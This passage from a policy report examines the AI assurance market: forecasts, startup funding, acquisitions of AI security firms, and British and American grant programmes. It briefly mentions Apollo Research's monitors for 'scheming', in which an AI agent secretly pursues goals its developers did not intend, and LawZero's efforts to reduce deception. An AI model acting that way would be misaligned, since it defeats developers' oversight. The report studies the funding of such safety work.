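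The UK government's 2025 roadmap gives a much higher figure, £18.8 billion by 2035, which requires growth of about 30% a year. That growth depends on removing barriers to AI adoption, so most of the extra £12.3 billion would come from companies using more AI and needing more checks on it, rather than from cheaper or better tools.

The highest forecast comes from Juniper Ventures, a San Francisco investment firm. It expects the world market for AI assurance technologies to grow from $1.6 billion in 2023 to $276 billion in 2030, according to Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways. The market would have to grow by about 109% a year.

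Juniper has a financial interest in the forecast. DNV, a Norwegian company that inspects and certifies ships and industrial equipment, put $2.5 million into Juniper's second fund and describes Juniper as investing exclusively in AI assurance. A firm that raises money to invest in one market benefits when other people believe the market will be huge. The forecast may still be right, but it needs support from people who don't share that interest.

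Other forecasts provide little support for Juniper's. Gartner (2026), a technology research and advisory firm, expects worldwide spending on securing AI to rise from $2.8 billion in 2026 to $7.7 billion in 2028. Juniper's market would reach about $63 billion in 2028 if it grew at a steady rate. Gartner's definition is narrower, since Juniper also includes alignment techniques and other technologies that barely exist yet. But a market of $7.7 billion in 2028 would have to grow sixfold in each of the next two years to reach Juniper's $276 billion in 2030.

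Estimates of total AI spending make the forecast look even less likely. According to ISE Magazine's *New Report Projects $8 Billion Opportunity for AI Systems Security by 2030*, the research firm Dell'Oro expects businesses to spend about $400 billion on AI systems in 2030. Juniper's figure would equal more than two-thirds of that. Dell'Oro's forecast for AI systems security is nearly $8 billion, or 2% of the total.

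Forrester's *AI Governance Software Spend Will See 30% CAGR From 2024 To 2030* gives a higher figure for a different group of products. It predicts that sales of off-the-shelf software that helps companies oversee their AI will reach $15.8 billion in 2030, or 7% of all spending on AI software. That implies total AI software spending of about $226 billion, less than Juniper expects for assurance technologies alone. AI spending may well grow faster than these firms predict, and Juniper also counts hardware and services, but assurance would still have to take a very large share of AI spending to reach Juniper's figure.

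Even forecasts for apparently similar products disagree. Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026), published in February, forecasts spending on AI governance of $492 million in 2026 and just over $1 billion in 2030. Forrester's figure for 2030 is about 15 times as high. Gartner's August forecast puts 2026 spending on governance platforms at only $275 million, although it may define the category more narrowly.

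| Forecast | What it covers | Start | End | Average growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Economics | British AI assurance (GVA) | £1.01 billion in 2024 | £6.53 billion in 2035 | 18% |
| UK government | British AI assurance (GVA), with fewer barriers to AI adoption | £1.01 billion in 2024 | £18.8 billion in 2035 | 30% |
| Juniper Ventures | AI assurance technologies worldwide | $1.6 billion in 2023 | $276 billion in 2030 | 109% |
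| Gartner, August 2026 | Securing AI worldwide | $2.8 billion in 2026 | $7.7 billion in 2028 | 65% |
| Gartner, February 2026 | AI governance | $492 million in 2026 | Over $1 billion in 2030 | At least 19% |
| Forrester | Off-the-shelf AI governance software | About $3.3 billion in 2024, calculated from the growth rate | $15.8 billion in 2030 | 30% |

Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways used Juniper's figure to estimate that British firms would earn almost £18 billion a year by 2030 if they won the same share of this market as they had of the world cyber security market in 2022, about 8.5%. The government's two forecasts imply that British assurance will be worth about £2.8 billion or £5 billion by then. These forecasts measure GVA rather than revenue, which explains only part of the difference. A government that based its subsidies on the £18 billion estimate would probably spend too much.

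### Where investors have put their money

Private funding has also grown, though the totals are uncertain. *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?*, an article by the market research company New Market Pitch, counts 54 funding rounds between January 2024 and May 2026. By this count, startups raised about $369 million in 2024, $626 million in 2025 and $439 million in the first five months of 2026.

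These totals depend on which companies New Market Pitch chose to include. It left out rounds of less than $300,000, rounds of undisclosed size, and companies that do safety work only as a sideline. Its nine rounds for 2026 don't include the $140 million that Alice, the red-teaming company, raised. Adding that deal would increase the year's total by almost a third.

The 2026 total also includes $150 million for LMArena, which ranks AI models largely by asking members of the public which of two answers they prefer. These rankings measure quality more than harm, so LMArena fits the definition of an AI safety tool only loosely. Without it, the total is $289 million, still three times the $96 million that New Market Pitch recorded for the same months of 2025.

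Some of the larger and more informative rounds were:

| Company | Main product | Amount | Round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | Interpretability tools | $150 million | Series B, 2026 |
| LMArena | Comparisons of AI models | $150 million | Series A, 2026 |
| Alice | Red-teaming | $140 million | Later-stage round, reported in 2026 |
| WitnessAI | Monitoring and control of AI use | $58 million | Later-stage round, 2026 |
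| JetStream Security | Oversight of AI systems | $34 million | First round, 2026 |
| Fiddler AI | Monitoring | $30 million | Series C, 2026 |
| Promptfoo | Simulated attacks | $18.4 million | Series A, 2025 |
| AIM Intelligence | Red-teaming | $7 million | Follow-on round, 2026 |
| Galtea | Evaluation | $3.2 million | Follow-on round, 2026 |
| Sequent | Mathematical proofs about software | $2.2 million | Early funding, reported in 2026 |

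The three largest funding rounds on New Market Pitch's list made up 82% of its total for early 2026, and the four smallest made up 4%. Three companies raised money for the first time, and JetStream received $34 million of their $41 million total. New companies may have received more, because very small rounds often go unannounced, but the large sums went to startups that investors already knew.

Most of these startups are American. North American companies received 97% of the money in early 2026, up from 71% in 2024. European companies raised about $56 million in six rounds during 2025, but Galtea's was the only European round on the list for early 2026. No British company was on that list, even though DSIT had named venture capital as one of Britain's strengths in assurance.

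British startups do find private investors. Safe Intelligence, which grew out of research at Imperial College London, makes tools for checking that machine-learning components behave reliably. It raised £4 million in a round led by the London firm Amadeus Capital Partners, according to Imperial College London's *Safe Intelligence raises £4m to build safe and reliable AI*. A £1 million grant would add a lot to a budget of that size but make little difference to a company like Goodfire.

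### Which products attract capital

Evaluation tools, monitoring, and tools for understanding or strengthening models received about 89% of the funding in early 2026. Products that help companies manage AI risk accounted for three of the nine rounds but only 9% of the funding. New Market Pitch found one round for a company focused on red-teaming and none for a company that mainly sold guardrails, which are filters on a model's inputs and outputs.

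Guardrail companies raised $51 million in 2024 and $21 million in 2025. By then, large security companies had bought some of the best-known makers, and New Market Pitch says guardrails now come as features of broader products. Investors have less reason to fund a new guardrail company if customers can get guardrails from a supplier they already use, so funding could fall without a drop in demand.

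Gartner's spending figures fit this explanation. It expects established vendors to keep their lead in governance platforms and AI gateways, which control the traffic between a company's software and its AI models, because these products build on systems that customers already have. Many startups are entering security for AI applications, where Gartner expects customers to spend $508 million in 2026, and control over how employees use AI, where it expects them to spend $433 million. However, Gartner puts nearly half of all spending on securing AI in an "other" category, so its figures give little information about smaller types of product.

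Goodfire's funding round counts against the argument that interpretability tools have few customers. New Market Pitch recorded no funding for its category of "model robustness" tools in 2024 and about $100 million in 2025, followed by Goodfire's $150 million round. One likely reason is that companies can use interpretability to edit or control their own models, as well as to find out whether a model is hiding something. Customers will pay for editing and control because they improve the product. Public money may still be necessary for finding out what models hide, particularly if researchers are to publish their results.

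Goodfire also accounts for all of the money in its category in 2026, and one company is weak evidence about a whole field. A large investment shows that investors expect sales, but it doesn't show that customers have already bought much. A funder could reasonably become more cautious about grants for commercial interpretability products without cutting its support for published research.

Techniques for aligning highly capable models are almost absent from these figures. None of New Market Pitch's six company categories is for new alignment methods. Among the companies in the table, Sequent comes closest with its mathematical proofs, and it raised $2.2 million. Frontier developers do a lot of alignment research themselves, so startup funding understates total private spending on it.

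### What happens when larger companies buy toolmakers

Large technology companies began buying these startups in 2024, and several more sales followed in 2025 and 2026. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, bought Robust Intelligence. F5, which sells software for running and protecting applications, bought CalypsoAI.

| Startup | Main product | Buyer | Year announced | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
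| Robust Intelligence | Model testing and AI firewall | Cisco | 2024 | Not announced |
| Protect AI | Security for AI models and applications | Palo Alto Networks | 2025 | $650 million |
| Lakera | AI firewall | Check Point | 2025 | Not announced |
| CalypsoAI | AI firewall and red-teaming | F5 | 2025 | $180 million |
| Pangea | Guardrails for AI applications | CrowdStrike | 2025 | $260 million |
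| Promptfoo | Simulated attacks | OpenAI | 2026 | Not announced |

All six startups sold security products, and all the buyers except OpenAI already sold security to businesses. The three known prices total $1.09 billion. Early investors in an AI firewall can therefore cite several recent acquisitions as a way to get their money back, so a public grant for such a product is less likely to make a difference. Startups that work on alignment or on rare, very large disasters have no comparable series of acquisitions.

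The acquiring companies have usually added the technology to their own product ranges. Cisco used Robust Intelligence's work in AI Defense, a security product it announced in January 2025, and Palo Alto Networks planned to add Protect AI's tools to its AI security platform, Prisma AIRS. This can spread a tool quickly because a large vendor has thousands of customers and a sales staff who already know them. A hospital that would not buy software from a startup with 20 employees may accept it as part of a larger contract.

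Customers can also lose out when a vendor is sold, because the new owner may stop selling the tool separately or raise its price. One small firm interviewed for the government's 2026 cyber security analysis didn't see monopoly as a problem yet, because so many new vendors were appearing, but worried that suppliers with growing product ranges might push prices up. Investors expected more consolidation, including among penetration testing companies.

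Independence matters more when a tool's owner also makes the models that the tool tests or protects. Companies that buy a firewall from Check Point lose little from its acquisition of Lakera, because Check Point doesn't train the models that the firewall protects. Promptfoo's sale to OpenAI matters more, because OpenAI makes some of the models that Promptfoo's customers test.

A sale can also change who benefits from an earlier subsidy. If a government has paid for part of a startup's research and an American security company then buys the startup, the sellers receive the gain and the buyer decides where the staff will work and what they will publish. The public still benefits if the tool reaches more customers, but a government that hoped to build a domestic industry may get much less than it expected. Gartner expects large security companies to buy more of these startups, so a sale is a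 likely outcome for a successful security startup.

### Investors and donors who focus on safety

A few investors choose companies specifically for their work on AI safety. One of them, Juniper, started its first fund in 2024. Two of its partners, Griff Bohm and Esben Kran, have profiles on the website of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Bohm founded three companies and sold two before turning to AI safety. Kran also founded Seldon Labs, an accelerator that runs a short programme to help AI safety startups get started.

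Geoff Ralston, a former president of the American startup accelerator Y Combinator, runs the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund. McKay reports in *Former YC President, Geoff Ralston, Launches Fund for "Safe AI" Startups* that the fund makes first investments of $100,000 and coaches founders who want to apply to Y Combinator. An investment of that size might pay for an early version of a software product, but not for years of research.

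These investors may accept more risk or wait longer for returns than an ordinary fund would, because they also care about safety. They still need some of their companies to make money. Juniper's second fund invested early in two companies whose products have fairly clear commercial uses: Alien Labs, which verifies the identity of people and AI agents, and Workshop Labs, which develops private AI systems for organisations with sensitive data.

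Companies that sell assurance have also become investors. DNV has invested in Juniper and in SplxAI, an AI security startup that had already sold its product to Fortune 500 companies. A firm like DNV can gain even if the shares it buys never rise much in value, because it learns about tools it might use in its own business.

Grants from companies and charities pay for some work that investors avoid. One example is the AI Safety Fund, a pool of more than $10 million from AI developers and philanthropic partners, according to *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by frontier developers. In a later round, 11 recipients shared more than $5 million, or roughly $460,000 each, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Their projects included a system at the California Institute of Technology for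 detecting biological threats that imitate known proteins.

Many specialist evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, have stayed non-profit. They test, for example, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and only a few frontier developers are likely to pay for such tests. An evaluator that depended on those developers for most of its income would also have a reason to avoid upsetting them. Donations reduce this conflict of interest, but less so when they come from the developers, as part of the AI Safety Fund's money does.

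Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, has received money from both donors and investors. The AI Safety Fund gave it a grant to build monitors for "scheming", in which an AI agent secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. These monitors would use only the agent's actions, not its internal workings. Apollo was also one of the first three investments of Juniper's second fund. Venture funds normally buy shares, which a charity can't sell, so Apollo probably has, or plans to have, a commercial side. Any business that uses AI agents could buy such a monitor, whereas only a handful of frontier developers would buy a test for biological weapons risk.

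## Up-front grants in Britain: how they work and what they funded

Investors and donors leave some safety work unfunded, and the British government has tried to fill part of the gap with grants, the simplest kind of push funding. A public body picks a project from a written proposal, agrees a budget with the applicant, and pays while the work is under way.

Six British programmes have offered grants for AI safety, security or trustworthiness since 2023. One of them, the Alignment Project, is a useful example because its rules are public and startups could apply. AISI launched it in July 2025 to fund research on making AI systems do what people intend and keeping them under human control.

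### From the call to the decision

A grant programme opens with a call for proposals, which tells applicants what the funder wants and when to apply. According to the AI Security Institute's *How to apply*, the Alignment Project's call was open for six weeks, from 30 July to 10 September 2025. Applicants could come from any university, startup, non-profit or independent team in the world, as long as they passed AISI's background checks.

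Applicants first sent a short expression of interest. AISI judged it on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use, and whether the project was likely to succeed with the proposed team and budget. It then gave each shortlisted applicant a research sponsor, who spent four weeks helping to improve the full proposal. A separate panel made the final assessment, so sponsors did not judge proposals they had worked on.

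The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, which is about 7.5% of all applications and 59% of those shortlisted. The short first stage spared about 700 unsuccessful applicants from writing a full proposal.

The programme awarded £27 million, or about £34,000 for each application it received. For a startup with an average chance of winning, that would easily justify a week of a founder's work on the application. A new company probably had a lower chance than an established university group, because AISI also considered each team's track record.

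The five criteria did not include additionality, meaning whether the project would have gone ahead without the grant. For AISI's earlier Challenge Fund, however, the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* promised priority for innovations that would not happen without the fund's support. The promise is hard to enforce, but it would give assessors a reason to mark down a company that had just raised money for the same work.

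AISI planned to announce its decisions between 5 and 19 November. Successful applicants then had a week to sign the funding agreement, and work was to start within two weeks of signing. Even on schedule, a project would start about four months after the call opened, which is a long wait for a startup that needs the money to hire its first engineer.

### How much of the cost a grant covers

Some grants pay the whole cost of a project, and others pay a fixed share. For the Alignment Project, AISI agrees a package with each recipient rather than setting a fixed share. The package can combine cash for salaries and other expenses, cloud computing credits and expert advice. It depends partly on whether the recipient is a university team, a startup or an independent researcher.

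Grants for businesses usually require matched funding. In 2026, Britain's innovation agency, Innovate UK, ran a competition called *AI Champions* that offered small and medium-sized companies up to 70% of the cost of a feasibility study, depending on their size. Each study had to cost between £150,000 and £250,000, so a company had to contribute at least £45,000 for the smallest project and £75,000 for the largest.

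Matched funding gives officials some information about the applicant. A company that puts in £75,000 presumably believes in the project, as do any investors who supplied the money. But the requirement suits tools that will earn money later. If most of a tool's benefits go to people who never pay for it, its maker will find it hard to raise even 30% of the cost.

### What payment in arrears does to a startup's cash

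The Alignment Project pays monthly in arrears, so recipients spend their own money first and claim it back. Before each payment, they must report on the milestones in their plan. AISI may make one payment in advance, but only in exceptional circumstances.

Suppose a startup wins a grant for a one-year project that costs £360,000, or £30,000 a month. It sends a report at the end of each month, and the money arrives a month later (the delay is an assumption, since the published rules don't set one). By the end of the second month, the startup has spent £60,000 and received nothing.

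The table compares a grant that covers the full cost with one that covers 70%. Each row except the last shows the position just before that day's payment arrives.

| Time | Total spent | Startup's own cash tied up, 100% grant | Startup's own cash tied up, 70% grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of month 2 | £60,000 | £60,000 | £60,000 |
| End of month 6 | £180,000 | £60,000 | £96,000 |
| End of month 12 | £360,000 | £60,000 | £150,000 |
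| After the last payment | £360,000 | £0 | £108,000 |

With full funding, the startup never needs more than £60,000 of its own money, and it eventually gets all of it back. With 70% funding, it needs up to £150,000 to cover its £108,000 share of the cost and two months of grant payments that haven't arrived yet. If AISI withheld payment for two months because of a missed milestone, the startup would need another £60,000 with full funding or £42,000 with 70% funding.

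A university can usually absorb a delay like this by paying salaries out of its other income. A startup without much revenue has to use its investors' money or borrow, and banks are often reluctant to lend to young companies with few assets. Payment in arrears therefore favours startups that have already raised money. Those startups are also more likely to have done the work without a grant, so a rule meant to protect taxpayers can reduce the grant's additionality.

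The rule does limit what the government can lose. If the startup in the example collapsed halfway through, AISI would have paid only for work that the startup had already reported. An advance of £60,000 would remove the cash problem in the fully funded case and put at most that amount of public money at risk. It might make sense to offer small companies such an advance as standard. Computing credits also help, since the startup doesn't have to pay for the computing and wait for a refund.

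### Reports and ownership

Most projects last six months to two years. AISI agrees with each recipient how often to report and provides templates. It may also hold check-in meetings. When the project ends, the recipient submits an evaluation of its findings, deliverables and impact, which AISI compares with the outcomes in the agreement.

Under the published guidance, the funding agreement determines who owns the results. AISI uses a standard agreement that recipients cannot negotiate, but other organisations that contribute to the Alignment Project may use their own terms. Investors will usually want to know that a startup owns its technology, so it should read the agreement before applying.

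The AI Security Institute (AISI) seems to want the work it funds to be both published and used commercially. It encourages applicants to publish by asking how they will share their findings. AISI's *The Alignment Project* also advertises investment from private funders for commercial alignment products, which would make little sense if recipients had to give everything away. A startup could do both by publishing a method and selling software that applies it.

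### Two early programmes for fair and trustworthy AI

The smallest of the six programmes was the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which gave four teams just over £500,000 in total and ended in March 2025. Although it was called a challenge, it awarded grants rather than prizes. Expert assessors chose the projects from proposals, and each team received up to £130,000, according to UKAuthority's *DSIT funds projects for fair AI in higher education and healthcare*. The Open University led a project on making AI fairer in higher education, and another team worked on bias in healthcare.

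These grants would probably have paid for one or two specialists for a year. That may be enough to test a bias-detection method on one organisation's data, but it would rarely be enough to turn the method into a product that other organisations could install without help.

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Innovate UK's parent body and the main public funder of British research, ran a much larger programme. In early 2024 it gave £19 million to 21 projects, an average of about £900,000 each. UKRI's *£19 million to accelerate trustworthy and responsible AI* lists a company as the leader of every project. The lead companies did not keep all the money, which was to support more than 116 businesses and research organisations, an average of five or six per project.

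Most of these companies were not making AI safety tools. Judging by the project titles, about seven of the 21 were:

- Etiq AI planned software for trustworthy AI.
- Nquiringminds worked on a "bill of materials" for AI, which is a list of the components in a system.
- RAIQC planned tools to evaluate medical imaging AI before sale and monitor it afterwards.
- Holistic AI worked on a risk-management platform to help insurers create products.
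- Wyser studied bias in ASR, which normally stands for automatic speech recognition.
- Aival planned software that lets hospitals check commercial radiology products on their own sites.
- Newton's Tree worked on a service for monitoring AI.

Algomo is a borderline case because its work on preventing false answers from AI in customer service might have become a separate tool or just an improvement to its own product. A few project titles, such as "Thema AI", are too vague to classify. The remaining projects mostly used AI for other purposes, including interior design, construction, energy saving and personalised learning.

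If the seven projects received the average amount, they got about £6.3 million in total. The rest of the programme may have made AI products more reliable, but a company that improves its own design software doesn't give anyone else a way to test AI, so the wider benefit is probably smaller. A government that wants more safety tools should therefore require grant recipients to build tools for checking other people's systems.

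The medical projects are among the more promising. A hospital that buys an AI product for reading scans can't easily tell whether it will work as well on local patients as it did in the manufacturer's tests. A tool like Aival's would let the hospital test this itself. Hospitals are also identifiable customers, so the grant could plausibly lead to a business.

UKRI's list dates from the start of the projects, so it shows what the companies promised rather than what they delivered. Some of the companies had already completed an earlier phase of the programme. Phased grants let a funder pay for a small study and then support only the best projects, although a startup may have to survive for several months without grant funding between phases.

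### AISI's smaller grants

AISI's first grant programme, run with UKRI, was the Systemic Safety Grants. Systemic safety concerns the institutions and infrastructure around AI, as well as the models. For example, a hospital could depend too heavily on one AI system, or deepfakes could make genuine recordings harder to trust. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* reported a first phase of £4 million for about 20 projects, with up to £200,000 each, and £8.5 million for the whole programme.

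The government announced these grants in May 2024. Applications closed on 26 November 2024, and the winners were due to receive their formal awards in February 2025, about nine months after the announcement. Universities, businesses, civil society groups and public bodies based in Britain could host a project, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024). Startups were eligible, but the programme was meant for exploratory research and proofs of concept, which suited academics at least as well.

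AISI opened its £5 million Challenge Fund in March 2025. The limit was again £200,000 per project, so the fund could pay for at least 25. The topics included protecting critical infrastructure, preventing misuse of AI, and human oversight of systems that act on their own. The UK government said the fund was for researchers and non-profits anywhere in the world, which left little room for ordinary startups. AISI aimed to announce the winners within 12 weeks of opening the fund.

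Non-profits may be good recipients if the aim is published research, but the Challenge Fund was a poor fit for commercial products. A founder who wanted to sell a monitoring system would have had to find an eligible partner, and £200,000 would have covered little of the cost of developing the system.

### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project made larger awards, between £50,000 and £1 million, with an average of about £450,000. The project began with just over £15 million and reached £27 million after more funders joined.

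Some of this funding comes from Canadian and Australian government bodies, charities, and companies such as Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. British public money may have attracted some of these contributions, which would make the programme good value for taxpayers, but the companies might have given the same money to safety researchers anyway.

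The AI Security Institute described three of the 60 projects in detail, and none belongs to a startup. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system called Scientist AI. One part proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero also trains the checking part to act as little as possible like an agent with goals, to make deception less likely. Another part tracks where web data came from and how trustworthy it is.

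In the second project, Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues use economic theory to study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. One of their questions is what an AI system should remember, since developers can make it forget information in ways that are impossible with a human employee.

In the third project, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method called Energy Conserving Descent. Developers can't easily predict which of many possible solutions ordinary training will produce. The new method follows a known probability distribution, so developers might be able to predict the result and steer training towards safer models. The researchers don't yet know whether this works with larger models.

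A government can reasonably fund these projects because they mainly produce knowledge that anyone can use. Investors would struggle to earn a return on a theory of incentives for AI agents, for example. But if the other 57 projects are similar, the programme has supported new ideas more than new tools. Most projects will run for about a year, so it is too early to judge their results.

The programme may not continue in the same form. When AISI announced the 60 awards, it promised to open another round that summer. It now says on its website that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, and mentions further "academic" grants instead. A startup that narrowly missed out therefore can't count on applying again, and an academic programme may not accept it.

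### Safeguarded AI

Safeguarded AI has the largest budget of the six programmes, at £59 million. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious and risky research, runs the programme. The aim is to use teams of AI agents to build mathematical models of important systems, such as critical software or computer-controlled machinery, and then prove that the systems are safe.

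The method needs a "world model", a mathematical description of how a system and its surroundings behave, and a specification of which outcomes count as safe. An AI system then produces a controller and a proof certificate, an argument that the controller meets the specification in that world model. A computer can check the certificate quickly, even if finding the proof was very hard. People would need to trust the world model, the specification and the checking program, but not the AI system that designed the controller.

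ARIA's *Funded projects* divides the work into theory, a software platform, social and institutional questions, and applications. The theory teams are developing a common language for world models and specifications. Universities lead at least 12 of the listed theory projects, including three at Oxford. Independent researchers and small research organisations, such as Topos Research UK, lead at least five others. ARIA marks several of the projects as closed.

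The budget also covers platform and application work, which suits companies better than the theory projects do. ARIA is also accepting applications for cybersecurity projects on a rolling basis, so startups don't have to wait for an annual call. If the theory succeeds, companies such as Sequent, which sells a tool for proving facts about software, could build on it without having paid for it. Nelson and Arrow used this kind of spillover to justify public support for basic research.

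### How much reached startups

The six programmes total about £115 million, counting only the first phase of the Systemic Safety Grants. ARIA accounts for about half of this.

| Programme | Budget | Awards | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness Innovation Challenge | Just over £500,000 | Four, up to £130,000 each | The Open University led one project |
| UKRI's trustworthy AI projects | £19 million | 21, about £900,000 on average | Companies led all 21, but about seven were making safety tools |
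| Systemic Safety Grants | £4 million in the first phase | About 20 planned, up to £200,000 each | Open to British universities, businesses, charities and public bodies |
| AISI Challenge Fund | £5 million | Up to £200,000 each | Intended for researchers and non-profits worldwide |
| Alignment Project | £27 million, partly from other countries and private funders | 60, from £50,000 to £1 million | Open to startups, but the three projects AISI highlighted belong to a non-profit and university teams |
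| Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Varies by type of work | Universities lead at least 12 of the theory projects |

Only UKRI's £19 million clearly went to projects led by companies, and only about £6 million of that, or about 5% of the £115 million, seems to have paid for safety tools. Startups' true share is probably higher because some may have won money from AISI or ARIA, although research partners also received part of UKRI's £6 million. Calculating the exact split between startups and universities would require the amount paid to each partner in each project.

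The Social Market Foundation briefing proposed £10 million of seed grants specifically for assurance technologies. None of the six programmes closely resembles this. Those that focused on safety were mostly for research, and the one led by companies mostly funded other kinds of AI product.

General AI competitions don't fill the gap either. Innovate UK's *Frontier AI Discovery* competition funds feasibility studies of new model designs, training methods, or control and learning algorithms. Innovate UK expects at least a quarter of the projects to develop foundation models, large models that can be adapted to many tasks. A startup with a new way to control AI might qualify, but one that tests other companies' chatbots probably wouldn't. The grants could also speed up AI development more than they improve safety.

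A low share for startups may be reasonable, because universities and non-profits are better placed to do work that nobody will buy, and the case for a subsidy is strongest there. But once a method works in a laboratory, someone has to turn it into software that a bank or hospital can use. Researchers at that stage often struggle to get funding because their work is too commercial for an academic grant and too early for investors.

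### What happened to the £11 million fund

DSIT announced the AI Assurance Innovation Fund in September 2025, and the UK government promised that the first round would open for applications in spring 2026. According to the OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), the fund was supposed to support research, pilot projects, prototypes and new assurance methods, particularly for highly capable AI systems.

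There is no public sign that this round ever opened, and no startup is known to have won money from it. Nearly all of the £11 million seems to have gone to the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the public laboratory that maintains Britain's measurement standards. In January 2026, DSIT gave NPL a four-year contract worth £10.5 million, excluding VAT, to set up a Centre for AI Measurement. NPL had already tested facial recognition systems for the police.

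NPL did not have to compete for the contract. DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026) justifies the direct award on the grounds that there was no competition for technical reasons and no reasonable alternative. This may be true of a national measurement centre, but the same case would be much harder to make for developing assurance tools in general, since DSIT's own research had found 84 specialised companies.

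NPL calls the centre a "cornerstone" of the fund, and Horton (2026), in *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement*, also describes it as central. If the £10.5 million came out of the £11 million, only £500,000 was left for everyone else, about the same as the total funding for the Fairness Innovation Challenge.

Statements to Parliament leave some doubt about this. In an answer dated 10 March 2026, published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the AI minister Kanishka Narayan listed the £11 million fund and the NPL centre as separate measures. He described the government as still "establishing" the fund, so a separate grant round may have been planned then.

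A week earlier, another minister, Baroness Lloyd, had answered a question about support for AI safety startups. According to Parallel Parliament's *New Businesses* (2026), she mentioned the NPL centre, the Sovereign AI Unit, which invests in British AI companies, and the AI Growth Lab, where companies can try out AI products under supervision, but not a grant round. In June, techUK said NPL and AISI were leading the innovation work in the government's roadmap through the new centre. The OECD still listed the fund as active in July but named no recipients.

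In September, NPL was still deciding what the centre should do first, and it asked for evidence by 9 October about which testing problems were most important (Crick, 2026, *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*). Startups could influence the centre's priorities by responding, but this is very different from receiving a grant to build a product.

The centre could still be a good use of the money. Its contract includes helping companies to develop and check new assurance products. It will also work on how to evaluate AI systems and measure their performance, which no single startup could easily charge for. That work should help all toolmakers, as well as buyers who can't tell a good tool from a bad one. However, the contract is worth only about £2.6 million a year, and startups that receive free advice will still need money for salaries.

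It is also unclear which department now runs the fund. In July 2026 the government broke up DSIT, moving AI strategy and AISI to the Cabinet Office and support for innovative companies to a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (UK government, *Machinery of Government changes*). The announcement does not mention AI assurance, which could plausibly belong to either. In September, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) reported that ministers had admitted that parts of DSIT had still not been reassigned.

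The reorganisation probably won't affect NPL much, because NPL has a contract until March 2030. It matters more to startups that were waiting for a grant round. They can't easily plan around a fund when they don't know whom to ask about it, and some may have delayed a project or turned down other money in the hope of a grant.

The autumn 2026 Budget may bring a larger opportunity. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) describes a £25 million challenge fund for British "AI and cyber security innovators", more than twice the size of the assurance fund. The fund is part of a £60 million plan to use AI agents to defend the country against cyber attacks. AISI will receive another £120 million for its own testing and research.

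The new fund should suit startups better than most of AISI's grants did. But cyber security is already the area private investors are most willing to fund, and a cyber defence fund may mainly support companies that use AI to protect ordinary computer systems. To add much to the supply of AI safety tools, the fund would have to reserve some money for protecting AI systems themselves, and favour projects that investors had turned down because most of the benefits would go to other people.

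## Grants in the United States, the European Union and other countries

American and European startups can also get government grants, but the largest programmes are open to small companies in almost any field of technology, so a maker of AI testing software competes with makers of satellites, medical devices and fermentation equipment. American programmes specifically for AI safety have mostly funded universities.

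### How the main American programme works

Congress created the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme in 1982. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026), every federal agency that spends at least $100 million a year on research by outside organisations must reserve 3.2% of that money for SBIR. Eleven agencies run SBIR programmes, and six of them also run Small Business Technology Transfer (STTR) programmes, which fund companies that work with a university or another research institution. Agencies awarded about $5.1 billion through the two programmes in the 2022 financial year.

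SBIR has three phases. Phase I pays for a short test of whether an idea is feasible, and Phase II pays for further development, usually including a prototype. In Phase III, the company tries to sell the result, and funding must come from outside the SBIR budget, such as from investors or an agency's ordinary purchasing budget. An agency can give a Phase III contract to an earlier SBIR winner without another competition, which may be worth more to a startup than the first two awards.

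Amounts vary between agencies. The National Science Foundation (NSF) pays up to $305,000 for a Phase I project of 6 to 18 months and up to $1.25 million for a Phase II project of about two years, according to Granted AI's *NSF turns SBIR/STTR back on with $250M*, a guide for applicants. NSF takes no shares in the companies it funds. A Phase I award covers overheads and a fee as well as direct costs, so a startup without investors can afford to take part. In Innovate UK's AI competition, by contrast, companies had to pay at least 30% of the cost themselves.

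A founder first sends NSF a short project pitch, which saves writing a full proposal for an idea that doesn't fit the programme. NSF invites suitable companies to submit full proposals, which it reviews after each of three annual deadlines. Between 2016 and 2025, NSF put more than $2 billion into over 1,600 companies. They later raised nearly $36 billion from private investors, though this doesn't show how much they would have raised without NSF.

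### The lapse of 2025 and the new law

The legal authority for SBIR and STTR expired on 30 September 2025. Agencies then stopped making new awards, according to *SBIR/STTR Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026) by the law firm Crowell & Moring. On 13 April 2026, President Trump signed a law that authorises both programmes until 30 September 2031. NSF reopened its programmes with $250 million.

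A gap this long can be a serious problem for a startup between phases. Suppose a company finished a 12-month, $305,000 Phase I project on the day the old law expired. Keeping the same team at work until the new law took effect would have cost about $165,000, and the company could not have won a Phase II award in the meantime.

The new law also requires agencies to limit how many proposals a company can submit, starting in the 2027 financial year. This should help newcomers compete with firms that apply for many awards. Agencies must also check applicants' funding and affiliations, and reject those with certain foreign links, such as a connection to a company on the US government's list of Chinese military companies. A startup could therefore lose access to SBIR by accepting money from some foreign investors.

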